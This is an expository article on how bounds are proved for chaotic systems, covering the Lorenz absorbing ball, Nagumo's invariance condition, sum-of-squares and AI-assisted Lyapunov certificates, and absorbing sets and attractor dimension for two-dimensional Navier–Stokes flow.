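# Absorbing Sets, Conserved Quantities and Lyapunov Bounds in Chaotic Systems

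## How a chaotic system can obey a guarantee

A dynamical system is a mathematical description of something that changes, such as the positions of the planets, the weather or a robot arm. It consists of a list of numbers that gives the present state and a rule for how those numbers change over time. Some dynamical systems are chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference in the starting state grows so fast that long forecasts become useless. For many chaotic systems, mathematicians can still prove facts about the whole future without forecasting it, for instance that the state will stay inside a certain region forever, or that some quantity will never exceed a certain value on average.

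### Phase space, trajectories and chaos

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave the subject its best-known example. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, took the M numbers that describe a state as the coordinates of a point in an M-dimensional space. This is phase space, and each of its points is a possible complete state of the system. As time passes the point moves, and the path it follows from a given start is a trajectory. The rule of motion has the form

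dx/dt = f(x),

where x stands for the whole state and f(x) for its velocity. If f is smooth, exactly one trajectory runs through each point, so the present state determines the future completely and chance plays no part.

Chaos is bounded motion in which nearby trajectories separate exponentially fast on average. (Lorenz described the phenomenon without using the word, as Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* points out.) The average rate of separation is the Lyapunov exponent, λ. If δ(t) is the gap at time t between two trajectories that start infinitesimally close together, then

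λ = lim (1/t) ln( |δ(t)| / |δ(0)| ) as t → ∞.

A negative Lyapunov exponent λ goes with motion that settles to a fixed point, a zero exponent goes with a repeating cycle, and a positive exponent typically goes with chaos. When λ is positive, 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, the time a small gap takes to grow by a factor of about 2.72.

The definition includes the word "bounded" because exponential separation alone does not make a system chaotic. Under the rule dx/dt = x, neighbouring trajectories separate exponentially, with λ = 1, but they go to infinity, so the system is not considered chaotic. Confinement is therefore part of the definition of chaos, and a system can be both unpredictable and confined without contradiction.

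### The Lorenz equations and their forecast limit

Lorenz's example has three variables:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)
dy/dt = rx − y − xz
dz/dt = xy − βz

The equations drastically simplify convection, the circulation in a fluid layer that is warm below and cold above. The variable x measures the strength of the circulation, y the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and z the departure of the vertical temperature profile from a straight line. The standard values are σ = 10, β = 8/3 and r = 28. Lorenz warned that such a severe truncation could not resemble real convection once the heating was strong. The equations have lasted more as a mathematical test case than as a model of fluids.

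At these values the system has two states of steady circulation, one in each direction, and both are unstable. Lorenz started a computer run close to the state of no motion and advanced it in steps of 0.01 time units. The trajectory spiralled outward around one of the steady states until about step 1,650, then crossed to the other and kept switching between them at irregular intervals.

Recent computations agree closely on the exponent. Magri, Novoa and Özalp (2026), in *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data*, give 0.9050, and Datta (2026), in *Structural Distinction in ODE and PDE Chaos*, obtained 0.906 ± 0.001. The Lyapunov time is therefore about 1.1 time units. A forecast limit follows, by a short argument that Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, set out. An initial error δ grows roughly as δe^(λt), and the forecast fails when the error reaches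 the largest size Δ that the forecaster can accept. Solving for the time gives

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

With λ = 0.9, an initial error δ of one millionth and an acceptable error Δ of 10, the ratio Δ/δ is ten million, its natural logarithm is 16.1, and T is about 18 time units. One turn around a spiral lasts about 0.7 units, so T covers about 25 turns. Better measurement extends this horizon very little. An initial error a thousand times smaller adds fewer than 8 units, and doubling the horizon requires an error ten million times smaller.

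The figure of 18 is rough. The exponent is an average, as the review *Predictability* stresses, and errors grow faster in some parts of phase space than in others. The formula also assumes that errors stay infinitesimal, but an error of 10 is large when the two steady states are only 24 apart. Even with a more refined estimate, the prediction time would still grow only logarithmically as the initial error shrinks. Lorenz concluded that no method can predict the sufficiently distant future unless the present is known exactly.

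Long-run statistics are much more reproducible than individual states. Magri and colleagues show two long Lorenz runs whose states differ at almost every moment but whose statistics nearly coincide. This regularity is encouraging, but simulations alone do not prove it.

### Conserved quantities, invariant sets and Lyapunov functions

The oldest kind of proof uses a conserved quantity, a function of the state that stays constant along each trajectory. A frictionless mass on a spring, in suitable units, obeys dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x, where x is the position and y is the velocity. The rate of change of x² + y² is 2xy − 2yx = 0, so each trajectory stays forever on the circle where it began.

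The disc x² + y² ≤ 1 is therefore an invariant set, meaning that no trajectory that starts inside ever leaves. (The full term is "forward-invariant", and many authors write "positively invariant".) An invariant set can also be as thin as a line. Knill notes in *The Lorenz System* that a trajectory of the Lorenz equations that starts on the z axis stays there, because the x and y velocities are zero when x = y = 0.

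Friction and outside driving usually destroy conservation, and then a weaker tool has to do the work. A Lyapunov function is a function V of the state whose rate of change along every trajectory has a known sign or bound. By the chain rule this rate is

dV/dt = ∇V · f(x),

where ∇V is the vector of V's partial derivatives. The right-hand side contains only the present state, so anyone can compute it without solving the equations. Lorenz used the idea as follows. Let Q be some measure of energy, and suppose that whenever Q is at least some value Q₁, dissipation removes it faster than the forcing can supply it, by a fixed margin. Then every trajectory must end up in the region where Q < Q₁ and stay there. His three equations meet the condition for a suitable Q, so a single ball eventually holds every trajectory.

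Knill warns students not to confuse the Lyapunov function with the Lyapunov exponent. The exponent is a single number that describes how the gap between two trajectories changes. It is a limit over infinite time, and for non-periodic trajectories it generally has to be computed numerically. The function has a value at each state, and its rate of change can be calculated with algebra. The Lorenz system has both a positive exponent and a Lyapunov function that decreases far from the origin.

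Shrinking volume does not guarantee that trajectories stay bounded, so a proof of boundedness needs a separate inequality, such as one from a Lyapunov function. In the Lorenz system, a small blob of starting states loses volume at the rate σ + 1 + β, about 13.67, everywhere in phase space. Lorenz calculated that only 0.00007 of the volume remains after a single turn. Datta treats this contraction as the reason the motion stays bounded. But the system dx/dt = x, dy/dt = −2y also shrinks every area at a constant rate, and almost all of its trajectories go to infinity.

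### Nagumo's condition

In 1942 Mitio Nagumo published the general test for an invariant set. In plain terms, no trajectory leaves a set if the motion never points outward on its boundary.

Livesay (2025), in *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones*, states it precisely. Let S be a closed set, meaning one that contains its own boundary, and let f be locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any state the velocity changes at most in proportion to the distance moved. Then S is invariant if and only if, at every x in S, the vector f(x) lies in the tangent cone of S at x. The tangent cone consists, roughly, of the directions that point from x into the set or along its edge, as *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) puts it. At an interior point every direction qualifies, so only the boundary requires any work. When S is the region V ≤ c, and ∇V does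 not vanish on its edge, the condition reduces to one line:

∇V · f(x) ≤ 0 wherever V(x) = c.

The boundary test relies on the Lipschitz assumption to ensure that each starting point has only one solution. *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (Aubin, 1999) distinguishes viability, where at least one solution from each starting point stays in the set, from invariance, where all of them do. The two coincide when solutions are unique. Without uniqueness, a set can pass the boundary test even though some solutions leave it. One example is the set x ≤ 0 under the rule dx/dt = √|x|. The velocity at the boundary point x = 0 is zero, so it doesn't point outward, but x = t²/4 is a solution that starts there and leaves the set immediately.

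Sources disagree about whether the set must be convex. *Positive Invariance Condition for Continuous Dynamical Systems Based on Nagumo Theorem* (2022) calls convexity critical, while Livesay's version holds for any closed set. The more general version is correct if it uses Bouligand's tangent cone. Several definitions of the cone agree on convex sets but can differ on others.

A more practical worry is that motion exactly along the boundary leaves no margin. Livesay's example is the spring again, with a small constant push ε added to the first equation. At the point (1, 0) the velocity becomes (ε, −1), which points slightly outward, so the unit disc is no longer invariant for any ε above zero. The effect is small, because the trajectories are now circles around (0, −ε), and one that starts in the disc never gets further than 1 + 2ε from the origin. By contrast, if every state moves straight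 towards the origin at a speed equal to its distance from it, the inward speed on the edge of the unit disc is 1. Livesay shows that the disc then remains invariant under any push smaller than one half.

### Why chaos does not defeat the proof

A forecast depends on the system's current state, and chaos turns a small error in that state into a large error in the forecast. Nagumo's condition is an inequality that must hold at every state on the boundary, so checking it doesn't require predicting which of them the system will reach. Suppose two Lorenz runs start one millionth apart inside an invariant ball. After 18 time units, both are still in the ball, but they may be circling different steady states, and nobody could have predicted which run would be where.

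The Lyapunov exponent depends on the derivatives of f along a trajectory, which measure how much the velocity differs between neighbouring states. Nagumo's condition depends only on the values of f on a region's boundary. A flow can therefore stretch small gaps rapidly inside the region and still point inward everywhere along the boundary. The stretched set of states then has to fold back on itself, which is how the Lorenz trajectory can wander for ever in a limited space.

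For the Lorenz equations, the guarantee of boundedness was much easier to prove than the irregular motion. Lorenz proved boundedness in a few lines, but his evidence for the irregular motion was a finite numerical run, and he said that his conclusions were not mathematically proven. Stephen Smale later included the question of the irregular motion in a list of 18 problems for the next century, and it remained open until Warwick Tucker settled it in 2002. According to *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), Tucker solved the equations by computer with interval arithmetic, which carries rigorous error bounds through every step.

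Chaos alone does not guarantee the inequality, though. Datta also studied a three-variable reduction of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of flame fronts. The reduction preserves volume, and no bounded set is guaranteed to contain its trajectories. Between about 2 and 9 time units, the running estimate of its exponent lay between 0.2 and 0.6, as it might for a weakly chaotic system. After about 10 units, the estimate grew rapidly and never levelled off. Someone who saw only the period from 2 to 9 units could easily have concluded that the trajectories stayed bounded.

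A proof about equations also does not automatically hold for a simulation of them. Lorenz showed that for systems like his, a small enough time step keeps the computed solution trapped as well. But the simplest stepping method does not keep a conserved quantity constant. For the frictionless spring with a step of 0.01, it multiplies x² + y² by 1.0001 at each step, so the computed energy grows by a factor of 2.7 over 100 time units, while the true energy does not change.

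### Kinds of guarantee

These guarantees cover different things, and the table gives the simplest inequality behind each kind. E is stored energy, which is never negative, and I is a quantity that drifts under a small disturbance.

| Guarantee | Inequality to check at each relevant state | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement for ever | dV/dt ≤ 0 wherever V = c | Where in the set the state will be |
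| Confinement for a long finite time | \|dI/dt\| ≤ ε, so that a drift of size D takes at least D/ε | What happens afterwards |
| A bound U on the long-run average of a quantity Φ | Φ + dV/dt ≤ U, with V bounded | How high Φ may briefly rise |
| A bound on energy exchanged | dE/dt ≤ power supplied from outside | How suddenly the stored energy may come out |
| Confinement by choice of action | Some permitted action gives dV/dt ≤ 0 wherever V = c | Whether the controller will take that action |

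In the third row, V is an auxiliary function, which Tobasco, Goluskin and Doering (2017), in *Optimal bounds and extremal trajectories for time averages in nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe as similar to a Lyapunov function but distinct from it. V may rise and fall, but because it stays bounded, its rate of change averages to zero over a long time and drops out, leaving a bound on Φ alone. Tobasco et al. point out that the calculation requires no knowledge of trajectories.

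The last row has a different logical form from the others. In the other rows, the equations alone determine the motion. In the last row, the motion also depends on choices, and the proof establishes only that a safe choice exists at every state on the boundary. Software engineers reason in a related way when they prove a program correct using an inductive invariant, a property that is true at the start and that every step of the program preserves. *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* (2020) treats this as the counterpart of an invariant set. An AI system that acts in the world also makes choices, and its surroundings are at least as hard to forecast as Lorenz's fluid. Could its designers define the permitted actions by a condition that every action must preserve, without having to predict each action's consequences?

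## Trapping regions and absorbing sets in the Lorenz equations

A short calculation gives the centre and radius of the ball in Lorenz's remark, and a time by which any given trajectory must be inside it. Stating this result exactly requires some new terms, and a single equation on a line is enough to show how they differ.

### Attractors, basins and the sets around them

In the equation dx/dt = x − x³, the velocity is zero at −1, 0 and 1. Every solution that starts above 0 converges to 1, and every solution that starts below 0 converges to −1. A solution that starts at exactly 0 stays there, but any perturbation sends it towards 1 or −1.

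An attractor is a smallest set that every trajectory starting near it approaches. This system has two, the points 1 and −1. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting points whose trajectories approach it, so the basin of 1 is the half-line x > 0.

A trapping region is a closed, bounded, invariant set on whose boundary the motion points inward. For the equation x′ = x − x³, the interval from 0.5 to 2 is a trapping region because the velocity is +0.375 at the left end and −6 at the right end. An absorbing set is a bounded set that all trajectories from any given bounded set of starting points enter within a finite time and then never leave. The interval from 0.5 to 2 is not absorbing, since trajectories that start below 0 never reach it, but the interval from −2 to 2 is.

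The global attractor is the compact (closed and bounded) set that the dynamics map exactly onto itself and that attracts every bounded set of starting points. Here it is the interval from −1 to 1, which is much larger than the two attractors together. The points in between belong to it because, however long one waits, trajectories that started close enough to 0 are still moving outward.

Knill calls any invariant region a trapping region, while Liao, Heide and colleagues (2024), in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Compute Trapping Regions for Lossless Quadratic Systems*, reserve the term for regions that every trajectory ends up in. An absorbing set need not be invariant. Bhattacharjee, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Regions for Quadratic Systems with Generalized Lossless Nonlinearities*, point out that every trajectory eventually stays inside a ball drawn around a trapping ellipsoid,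 but one that starts inside the ball and outside the ellipsoid may leave the ball before returning for good.

In the Lorenz equations with r = 24.5 and σ and β at their standard values, a chaotic attractor coexists with two stable steady states (Kuznetsov, Mokaev and colleagues, 2021, *Analytical and numerical study of the hidden boundary of practical stability*). One absorbing ball contains all three attractors, so knowing the ball doesn't reveal which basin of attraction a starting point belongs to. Simulation may not reveal this either. At r = 24, Kuznetsov and colleagues followed one run that looked chaotic for 226,000 time units before the chaos collapsed.

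### The absorbing ball, line by line

Take V = x² + y² + (z − σ − r)², the squared distance from the point (0, 0, σ + r). Along a trajectory,

dV/dt = 2xσ(y − x) + 2y(rx − y − xz) + 2(z − σ − r)(xy − βz).

The second product contains −2xyz and the third contains +2xyz, so the cubic terms cancel. The terms in xy are 2σxy, 2rxy and −2(σ + r)xy, and they cancel as well, which is the reason for putting the centre at height σ + r. What remains is

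dV/dt = −2σx² − 2y² − 2βz² + 2β(σ + r)z.

Adding 2V to both sides removes y. Completing the square in z then gives

dV/dt = −2V + β²(σ + r)²/(2(β − 1)) − 2(σ − 1)x² − 2(β − 1)(z − z₀)²,

where z₀ = (β − 2)(σ + r)/(2(β − 1)). If σ ≥ 1 and β > 1, the last two terms are never positive, and dropping them leaves

dV/dt ≤ −2V + β²(σ + r)²/(2(β − 1)).

At the standard values the centre is (0, 0, 38), z₀ is 7.6 and the constant is 3,080.5. The right-hand side is zero when V = 1,540.3. Call this value R², so that R is about 39.2. The inequality now reads dV/dt ≤ −2(V − R²), and integrating it gives

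V(t) − R² ≤ (V(0) − R²)e^(−2t).

A trajectory that starts within 39.2 of the centre therefore stays within that distance, and one that starts outside comes arbitrarily close to the ball. Röbenack, Voßwinkel and Richter (2018), in *Automatic Generation of Bounds for Polynomial Systems*, give the exact radius as 152/√15 and trace it to a 1987 paper by Leonov, Bunin and Koksch. For parameters outside the range of this proof, Li, Lu and colleagues (2006), in *Estimating the ultimate bound and positively invariant set for the Lorenz system*, derived an ellipsoid that works for all positive parameter values.

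At two points on the surface, (0, 24.8, 7.6) and (0, −24.8, 7.6), the dropped terms vanish and the motion is tangent to the sphere. The ball of radius 39.2 is therefore invariant but has no margin at those points. A ball of radius 40 is a proper trapping region, because the inward speed is at least 1.5 everywhere on its surface. This margin matters when outside disturbances push the system.

The time of entry follows from the same formula. A trajectory that starts at distance D from the centre, with D above 40, is inside the ball of radius 40 no later than

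t = ½ ln( (D² − R²)/(1600 − R²) ).

For D = 1,000 this is 4.9 time units, and for D = 1,000,000 it is 11.8. Each tenfold increase in distance adds only 2.3 time units. A forecast that starts with an error of one millionth fails after about 18 time units. Someone who knows only that the state is within a million units of the centre cannot forecast it, but can be certain it will be in the ball 12 time units from now.

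### How loose the ball is

The ball reaches up to z = 77.2, but Goluskin (2018), in *Bounding extrema over global attractors using polynomial optimization*, found that the largest z on the attractor is about 48.4. A certificate gives an upper bound of 48.36, and a trajectory that starts next to the unstable state of no motion reaches this height. (A certificate is a function that proves a guarantee once someone has checked an inequality on it at every relevant state; V above is an example.) Ordinary simulations of ten million steps from random starts got only the first one or two digits of such extremes right.

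The ball is also about twice as wide as it needs to be in the x direction, extending to 39.2 while the attractor reaches only 19.8. Its volume is about 253,000 cubic units, while the attractor has zero volume. Knill obtains the attracting set by letting a trapping ellipsoid flow forward and keeping only the points that lie in its image at every later time. Since the flow shrinks volume at a constant rate, the volume of these images tends to zero, so the set contained in all of them has zero volume.

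The simpler function V = y² + (z − r)² gives a tighter bound on z. The variable x drops out of dV/dt, and the same steps as before give a cylinder of radius 28.9 around the line y = 0, z = 28, so z cannot exceed 56.9 in the long run. The cylinder does not bound x, but dx/dt = σ(y − x) always moves x towards y, so x cannot remain beyond 28.9 in either direction.

| Set that eventually holds every trajectory | Greatest z in it |
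|---|---|
| Ellipsoid centred at z = 56, from Knill's function V = rx² + σy² + σ(z − 2r)² | 113.8 |
| Ball centred at z = 38 | 77.2 |
| Ball centred at z = 36.1 (Röbenack and colleagues) | 74.3 |
| Nearly the smallest possible ball, centred at z = 29.96 (Goluskin) | 62.7 |
| Cylinder y² + (z − 28)² ≤ 28.9² | 56.9 |
| Region from a polynomial V of degree 4 (Goluskin) | 48.45 |
| Region from a polynomial V of degree 6 (Goluskin) | 48.36 |

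Every trajectory ends up in each of these sets, so it also ends up in their intersection. Röbenack and colleagues intersected 500 ellipsoids and enclosed the attractor more tightly than any single ellipsoid did.

### Finding certificates by hand and by algebra

There is no general method for finding a suitable V. In practice, people start from something like an energy and adjust it until the troublesome terms cancel. For a quadratic V and a system like Lorenz's, the cubic terms in dV/dt must cancel. Otherwise they would outgrow all the other terms far from the origin, and because they change sign when the state is negated, V would grow in some directions. When Röbenack and colleagues tried ellipsoids at random, they found no valid one with different weights on y² and z², because unequal weights leave a multiple of xyz in dV/dt.

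Many models of fluids have quadratic terms that only move energy from one variable to another, as xz and xy do in the Lorenz equations. For these models, finding a ball means finding a good centre. Liao and colleagues rewrote this search as a convex optimization problem, in which every local optimum is a global one. A solver can then either find a centre or show that there is no ball outside which energy steadily falls, and the method works for systems with up to about 100 variables. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extended the approach to systems that conserve only a weighted energy, for which the natural shape is an ellipsoid.

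Quantifier elimination is an algebraic procedure that turns a statement containing "for every x" into an equivalent one without it. For example, "x² + bx + 1 > 0 for every x" becomes b² < 4. Röbenack and colleagues applied it to the condition that dV/dt < 0 at every state where V > c², with V the squared distance from (0, 0, σ + r). In about a quarter of a second, the computer returned conditions on c and the three parameters that reproduce the radius of 39.2. Because these conditions are equivalent to the original one, they also prove that this V cannot yield a smaller radius. However, the computation required grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. When Röbenack and colleagues left both the centre and the Lorenz parameters open, the output was 868 kilobytes of text, which they could not simplify.

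### The sum-of-squares method

Certificates often require a proof that some polynomial is never negative. Deciding this is computationally intractable in general, but there is a convenient shortcut. If the polynomial can be written as a sum of squares, it obviously cannot be negative. Take

p(x) = x⁴ − 2x² − 4x + 6.

The polynomial p(x) = x⁴ − 2x² − 4x + 6 is positive for all real x, because it equals (x² − 2)² + 2(x − 1)² and the two squares are never both zero. This is not obvious from the coefficients, and p(x) falls below 0.3 near x = 1.3.

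A computer can find such a formula by choosing a in the identity p(x) = (x² − a)² + (2a − 2)x² − 4x + (6 − a²), which holds for every number a. The terms after the first square form a quadratic in x, which is a sum of squares whenever its leading coefficient is positive and its discriminant is zero or negative. Both conditions hold for any a between about 1.57 and 2. With more variables there are many such free numbers, but the permitted combinations still form a convex set, which standard semidefinite programming software can search efficiently.

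The hand proof for the Lorenz ball is already of this type. At the standard values,

3,080.5 − 2V − dV/dt = 18x² + (10/3)(z − 7.6)².

A computer can find identities like this one when V has dozens of coefficients. To bound a quantity Φ, Goluskin searched for a polynomial V, a positive number λ and the smallest number C such that V − Φ and C − V − λ dV/dt are both sums of squares. The second condition makes the region V ≤ C attract every trajectory, and the first ensures that Φ is at most C inside it. For Φ = z, the bound was 56.9 with V of degree 2, 48.45 with degree 4 and 48.36 with degree 6.

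Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares, so the method can miss a valid certificate. The solver also works with rounded numbers, and Goluskin states that the published bounds do not meet the standards of rigor for a computer-assisted proof, although interval arithmetic could make them do so.

### Trained models that propose certificates

Checking a certificate is usually much easier than finding one, so it makes sense to use a model to guess candidates. In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to produce a Lyapunov function V from a system of equations. Since nobody knows how to solve random systems in bulk, they built the training examples backwards, choosing V first and then equations for which V never increases. On random polynomial systems with up to five equations,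 their best model found a function for 10.1% of cases, against 2.1% for the best existing tool. It is unclear how many of the remaining systems have one. On polynomial systems known to be solvable, a model scored 84%, while 25 first-year master's students, with half an hour for three systems each, scored 9%.

These searches look for a function V that satisfies a stricter inequality than the one used for the Lorenz ball. V must have its minimum at a steady state and never increase along trajectories, which proves that the steady state is stable. At the standard parameters the Lorenz equations have no stable steady state, so no such function exists. A search for an absorbing set would follow the same two steps of guessing a function and then checking it.

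Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, had a small language model propose only the terms of V, such as x₁² or x₁e^(x₁), and used a convex program to find the coefficients. Their system found accepted functions for 92 of 109 examples from the control literature, compared with 68 for SOSTOOLS, a standard sum-of-squares package, and 41 for the 2024 transformer. Separating the two steps appears to help a good deal, since when Fu and colleagues kept the older transformer's terms but refitted its coefficients, its successes on 600 synthetic systems rose from 141 to 263. However, their acceptance test relied partly on numerical sampling, so an accepted function does not always come with a proof.

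*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) closed that gap. Its language model proposes a certificate, and every inequality then goes either to a solver that tries to rule out counterexamples or to Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. The model may rewrite a failed proof but not the statement to be proved. The system verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems, which covered both stability and invariant sets. Older tools reported 19 successes between them on the 51 problems that at least one of them could handle, but only 11 survived exact checking. Of the other eight, four relied on a solver's approximate answer and four failed the recheck.

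### When no certificate turns up

A failed search does not show that trajectories escape. Often the search covered the wrong family of functions. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) discusses a system that looks harmless:

dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y.

The function log(1 + x²) + y² proves that every trajectory converges to the origin. Yet no polynomial Lyapunov function exists, and *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* rules out ratios of polynomials too. On a trajectory that starts with y = 10, x grows 810-fold before it starts to shrink, and this factor increases exponentially with the initial y. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) attributes the lack of a polynomial Lyapunov function to this fast growth far from the origin, which polynomials cannot match.

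In homogeneous systems, every term has the same degree and the motion looks alike at all scales. That explanation left open the possibility that such systems always have a homogeneous polynomial Lyapunov function when they are globally asymptotically stable. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, ruled this out with a cubic example in two variables. They found it using GPT-5.6-Sol Pro and checked the proof in Lean. During each turn around the origin, a trajectory's distance from the origin grows as much as 34-fold, but over the full turn it shrinks by a factor of 535. An explicit Lyapunov function containing an exponential proves that every trajectory converges to the origin, but no homogeneous polynomial of any degree can serve as one.

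In other cases the family is large enough, but the software stops without an answer. Alfarano and colleagues tested their two checkers on functions that were correct by construction. With a ten-minute limit, one checker timed out on 17% of these functions and the other on 10%.

Sometimes every trajectory is bounded but there is no absorbing set. Liao and colleagues give the most extreme example, dx/dt = 0, where every point stays where it starts. The frictionless spring is another example, because its circular trajectories can be arbitrarily large.

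Proving that motion is unbounded takes a separate argument, usually an explicit trajectory that escapes. For example, the equation dx/dt = 1 + x² has the solutions x = tan(t + c), where c depends on the initial condition, and each solution reaches infinity in less than π time units.

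## Absorbing balls and global attractors in partial differential equations

The state of the Lorenz system is three numbers, while the state of a real fluid is a field, with a velocity at every point. This field obeys a partial differential equation, which contains derivatives in space as well as in time. Some of these equations also have absorbing balls, and the proofs again start by differentiating an energy. But their phase space is infinite-dimensional, so a bounded sequence of states need not have a convergent subsequence, whereas in three dimensions it always does.

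### Bounded sets that are not compact

Describing a field u(x) takes infinitely many numbers, for instance the amplitudes of all the sine and cosine waves that add up to it. To measure its size we need a norm. The commonest is the L² norm,

|u| = ( ∫ |u(x)|² dx )^(1/2).

For a fluid of constant density, |u|² is proportional to the kinetic energy.

In three dimensions every closed, bounded set is compact, but in infinitely many dimensions the unit ball is not. A compact set can be covered by finitely many balls of any given radius. The waves sin(nx)/√π on the interval from 0 to 2π, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, all have L² norm 1, so they lie in the unit ball, but any two of them are √2 apart. A ball of radius ½ can therefore contain at most one of these waves, and covering them all takes infinitely many such balls. A trajectory could stay in the unit ball for ever while moving into finer and finer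 waves, without settling near any state.

Any claim that a field "stays bounded" also has to specify the norm. The gradient of the nth wave has norm n, so this family of waves is bounded in L² but unbounded in a norm that includes the gradient.

### The energy estimate for two-dimensional flow

The Navier–Stokes equations for an incompressible fluid under a steady force f are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = νΔu + f, ∇·u = 0,

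where u is the velocity, p the pressure and ν the viscosity. Suppose the fluid fills a square of side L with periodic boundaries, so that whatever flows out of one side comes in at the opposite one, and that the average velocity is zero. The standard estimate, which Robinson, in *Infinite-Dimensional Dynamical Systems*, works through line by line, starts by multiplying the first equation by u and integrating over the square.

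The transport term (u·∇)u then becomes the integral of u·∇(|u|²/2). Integration by parts turns this into −½∫|u|²(∇·u) dx, which is zero because ∇·u = 0. Physically, the flow carries kinetic energy from place to place without creating any. The pressure term vanishes for the same reason. This cancellation does the same job as the cancellation of the xyz terms in the Lorenz proof, and it leaves

½ d|u|²/dt = −ν|∇u|² + ∫ f·u dx.

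The Poincaré inequality, λ₁|u|² ≤ |∇u|², converts the viscous term into a damping of |u| itself. Here λ₁ = (2π/L)². A field whose average is zero has to vary across the square, and the gentlest way to do so is with one wave per side. The integral of f·u is at most |f||u|, so after division by |u|,

d|u|/dt ≤ −νλ₁|u| + |f|,

and therefore

|u(t)| ≤ |u(0)|e^(−νλ₁t) + (|f|/(νλ₁))(1 − e^(−νλ₁t)).

The ball of radius |f|/(νλ₁) is invariant, and any larger ball is absorbing. *Attractors. Then and now* (Zelik, 2022) defines dissipativity for partial differential equations using a bound of this general type, with a decaying term that depends on the initial condition and a constant that does not.

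No smaller radius works for every force. If f points along x and varies as sin(2πy/L), then u = f/(νλ₁) is an exact steady solution, and it lies on the surface of the ball.

Entry into the ball can be slow. For a fluid as viscous as water in a square one metre wide, 1/(νλ₁) is about 7 hours. A flow that starts at a million times the ball's radius is certain to be within twice the radius after 13.8 of these intervals, or about four days.

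The Grashof number compares the strength of the forcing with the viscosity:

G = |f|/(ν²λ₁).

G has no units, and the radius of the ball is νG. If U is the root-mean-square speed, then |u| = UL, so the estimate also shows that the Reynolds number UL/ν, the usual measure of how turbulent a flow is, cannot stay above G by any fixed margin. The proof also works for a region with no-slip walls, where the fluid sticks to the boundary, although λ₁ then has a different value.

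### A second ball and the global attractor

The ball in L² is not compact, so the proof needs a second ball in a stronger norm. For this, Robinson multiplies the equation by −Δu instead of u. In periodic two-dimensional flow the transport term integrates to zero once more. The reason is that |∇u| measures the total vorticity, or local spin, and a two-dimensional flow moves vorticity around without strengthening it. (In three dimensions a flow can stretch vortices and strengthen them, so this step fails.) The result is

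d|∇u|²/dt ≤ −νλ₁|∇u|² + |f|²/ν,

which eventually brings |∇u| as close as one likes to νλ₁^(1/2)G or below it.

The inequality may not apply at the start, because an initial field can have finite energy and an infinite gradient. But viscosity removes energy at a rate proportional to |∇u|², and it can remove only a finite amount over any finite time. So |∇u| must be finite at some moment soon after the start, and the inequality applies from then on.

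No-slip walls make the bound on the velocity gradient much weaker. According to *A discrete data assimilation scheme* (2016), every state on the attractor satisfies |u| ≤ νG with either kind of boundary, but with no-slip walls the gradient bound is multiplied by exp(G⁴/2). At G = 10 this factor has 2,172 digits. The bound still proves compactness, which only requires a finite number, but it is useless for estimating how steep the gradients will get. For periodic flow, *Continuous Data Assimilation with Stochastically Noisy Data* (2014) adds a bound on the second derivatives that grows only like (1 + G)². In two dimensions, this also limits the speed at every point.

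The second ball is compact because the gradients of its states are bounded. If |∇u| ≤ M, the waves with wavenumber above k contribute at most M²/k² to |u|². The fine waves that prevented the unit ball from being compact therefore have small amplitudes here, and for any desired accuracy, a finite number of coarse waves is enough to describe every state in the ball.

Robinson proves that a global attractor exists if and only if some compact set attracts every bounded set of initial conditions. The construction is essentially Knill's for the Lorenz equations, with the compact absorbing set in place of the ellipsoid. For two-dimensional flow, the attractor consists of all states that lie on solutions defined and bounded for all past and future time. *Navier-Stokes equations on a rapidly rotating sphere* (2013) recalls that when the forcing is weak enough for G to fall below some threshold, the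 attractor is a single stable steady state.

### The dimension of the attractor

At larger G the attractor can be complicated, but its fractal (or box-counting) dimension is still finite. A set has fractal dimension d if covering it with balls of radius ε takes about ε^(−d) balls for small ε. A line segment has d = 1 and a square has d = 2, but d need not be a whole number.

The usual proof bounds the attractor's dimension by tracking how small volumes grow or shrink. A system has one Lyapunov exponent for each dimension of its phase space, and the exponent λ of the Lorenz system is the largest of three. The sum of the n largest exponents is the average rate at which n-dimensional volumes grow. If that sum is negative everywhere on the attractor, in a suitably uniform sense, the attractor's dimension is at most n.

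Ilyin, Kostianko and Zelik (2022), in *Applications of the Lieb–Thirring and other bounds for orthonormal systems*, carry this out for a region of area |Ω| with no-slip walls. Their bound on the sum is

−(πν/|Ω|)n² + c|f|²|Ω|/(8πν³),

where c is a constant no greater than about 0.232. The negative part comes from viscosity. Among n independent disturbances some must be fine-grained, and viscosity damps those strongly, so the total damping grows like n². The positive part comes from the shear in the flow, which feeds the disturbances, and the energy estimate limits its long-run average. Setting the sum to zero gives

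dimension ≤ 0.054 G, with G = |f||Ω|/ν².

(This version of the Grashof number uses the area in place of 1/λ₁, which changes the constants but not the exponents.)

Older proofs allowed every disturbance to concentrate where the shear is strongest, so the positive term grew in proportion to n and the bound on the dimension was proportional to G². Independent disturbances cannot all concentrate in one place, however, and the newer argument limits their concentration using the Lieb–Thirring inequality, which comes from quantum physics. At G = 10,000, the older argument bounds the dimension by about 239,000 and the newer one by 542.

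With periodic boundaries, better control of the vorticity reduces the exponent to 2/3, apart from a logarithm. Positive lower bounds hold only for specially chosen forces, because a force with a single stable steady state gives dimension zero. To prove such a bound, mathematicians look for a steady flow with many independent unstable directions. The solutions that leave the steady flow along these directions belong to the attractor, so its dimension is at least the number of directions.

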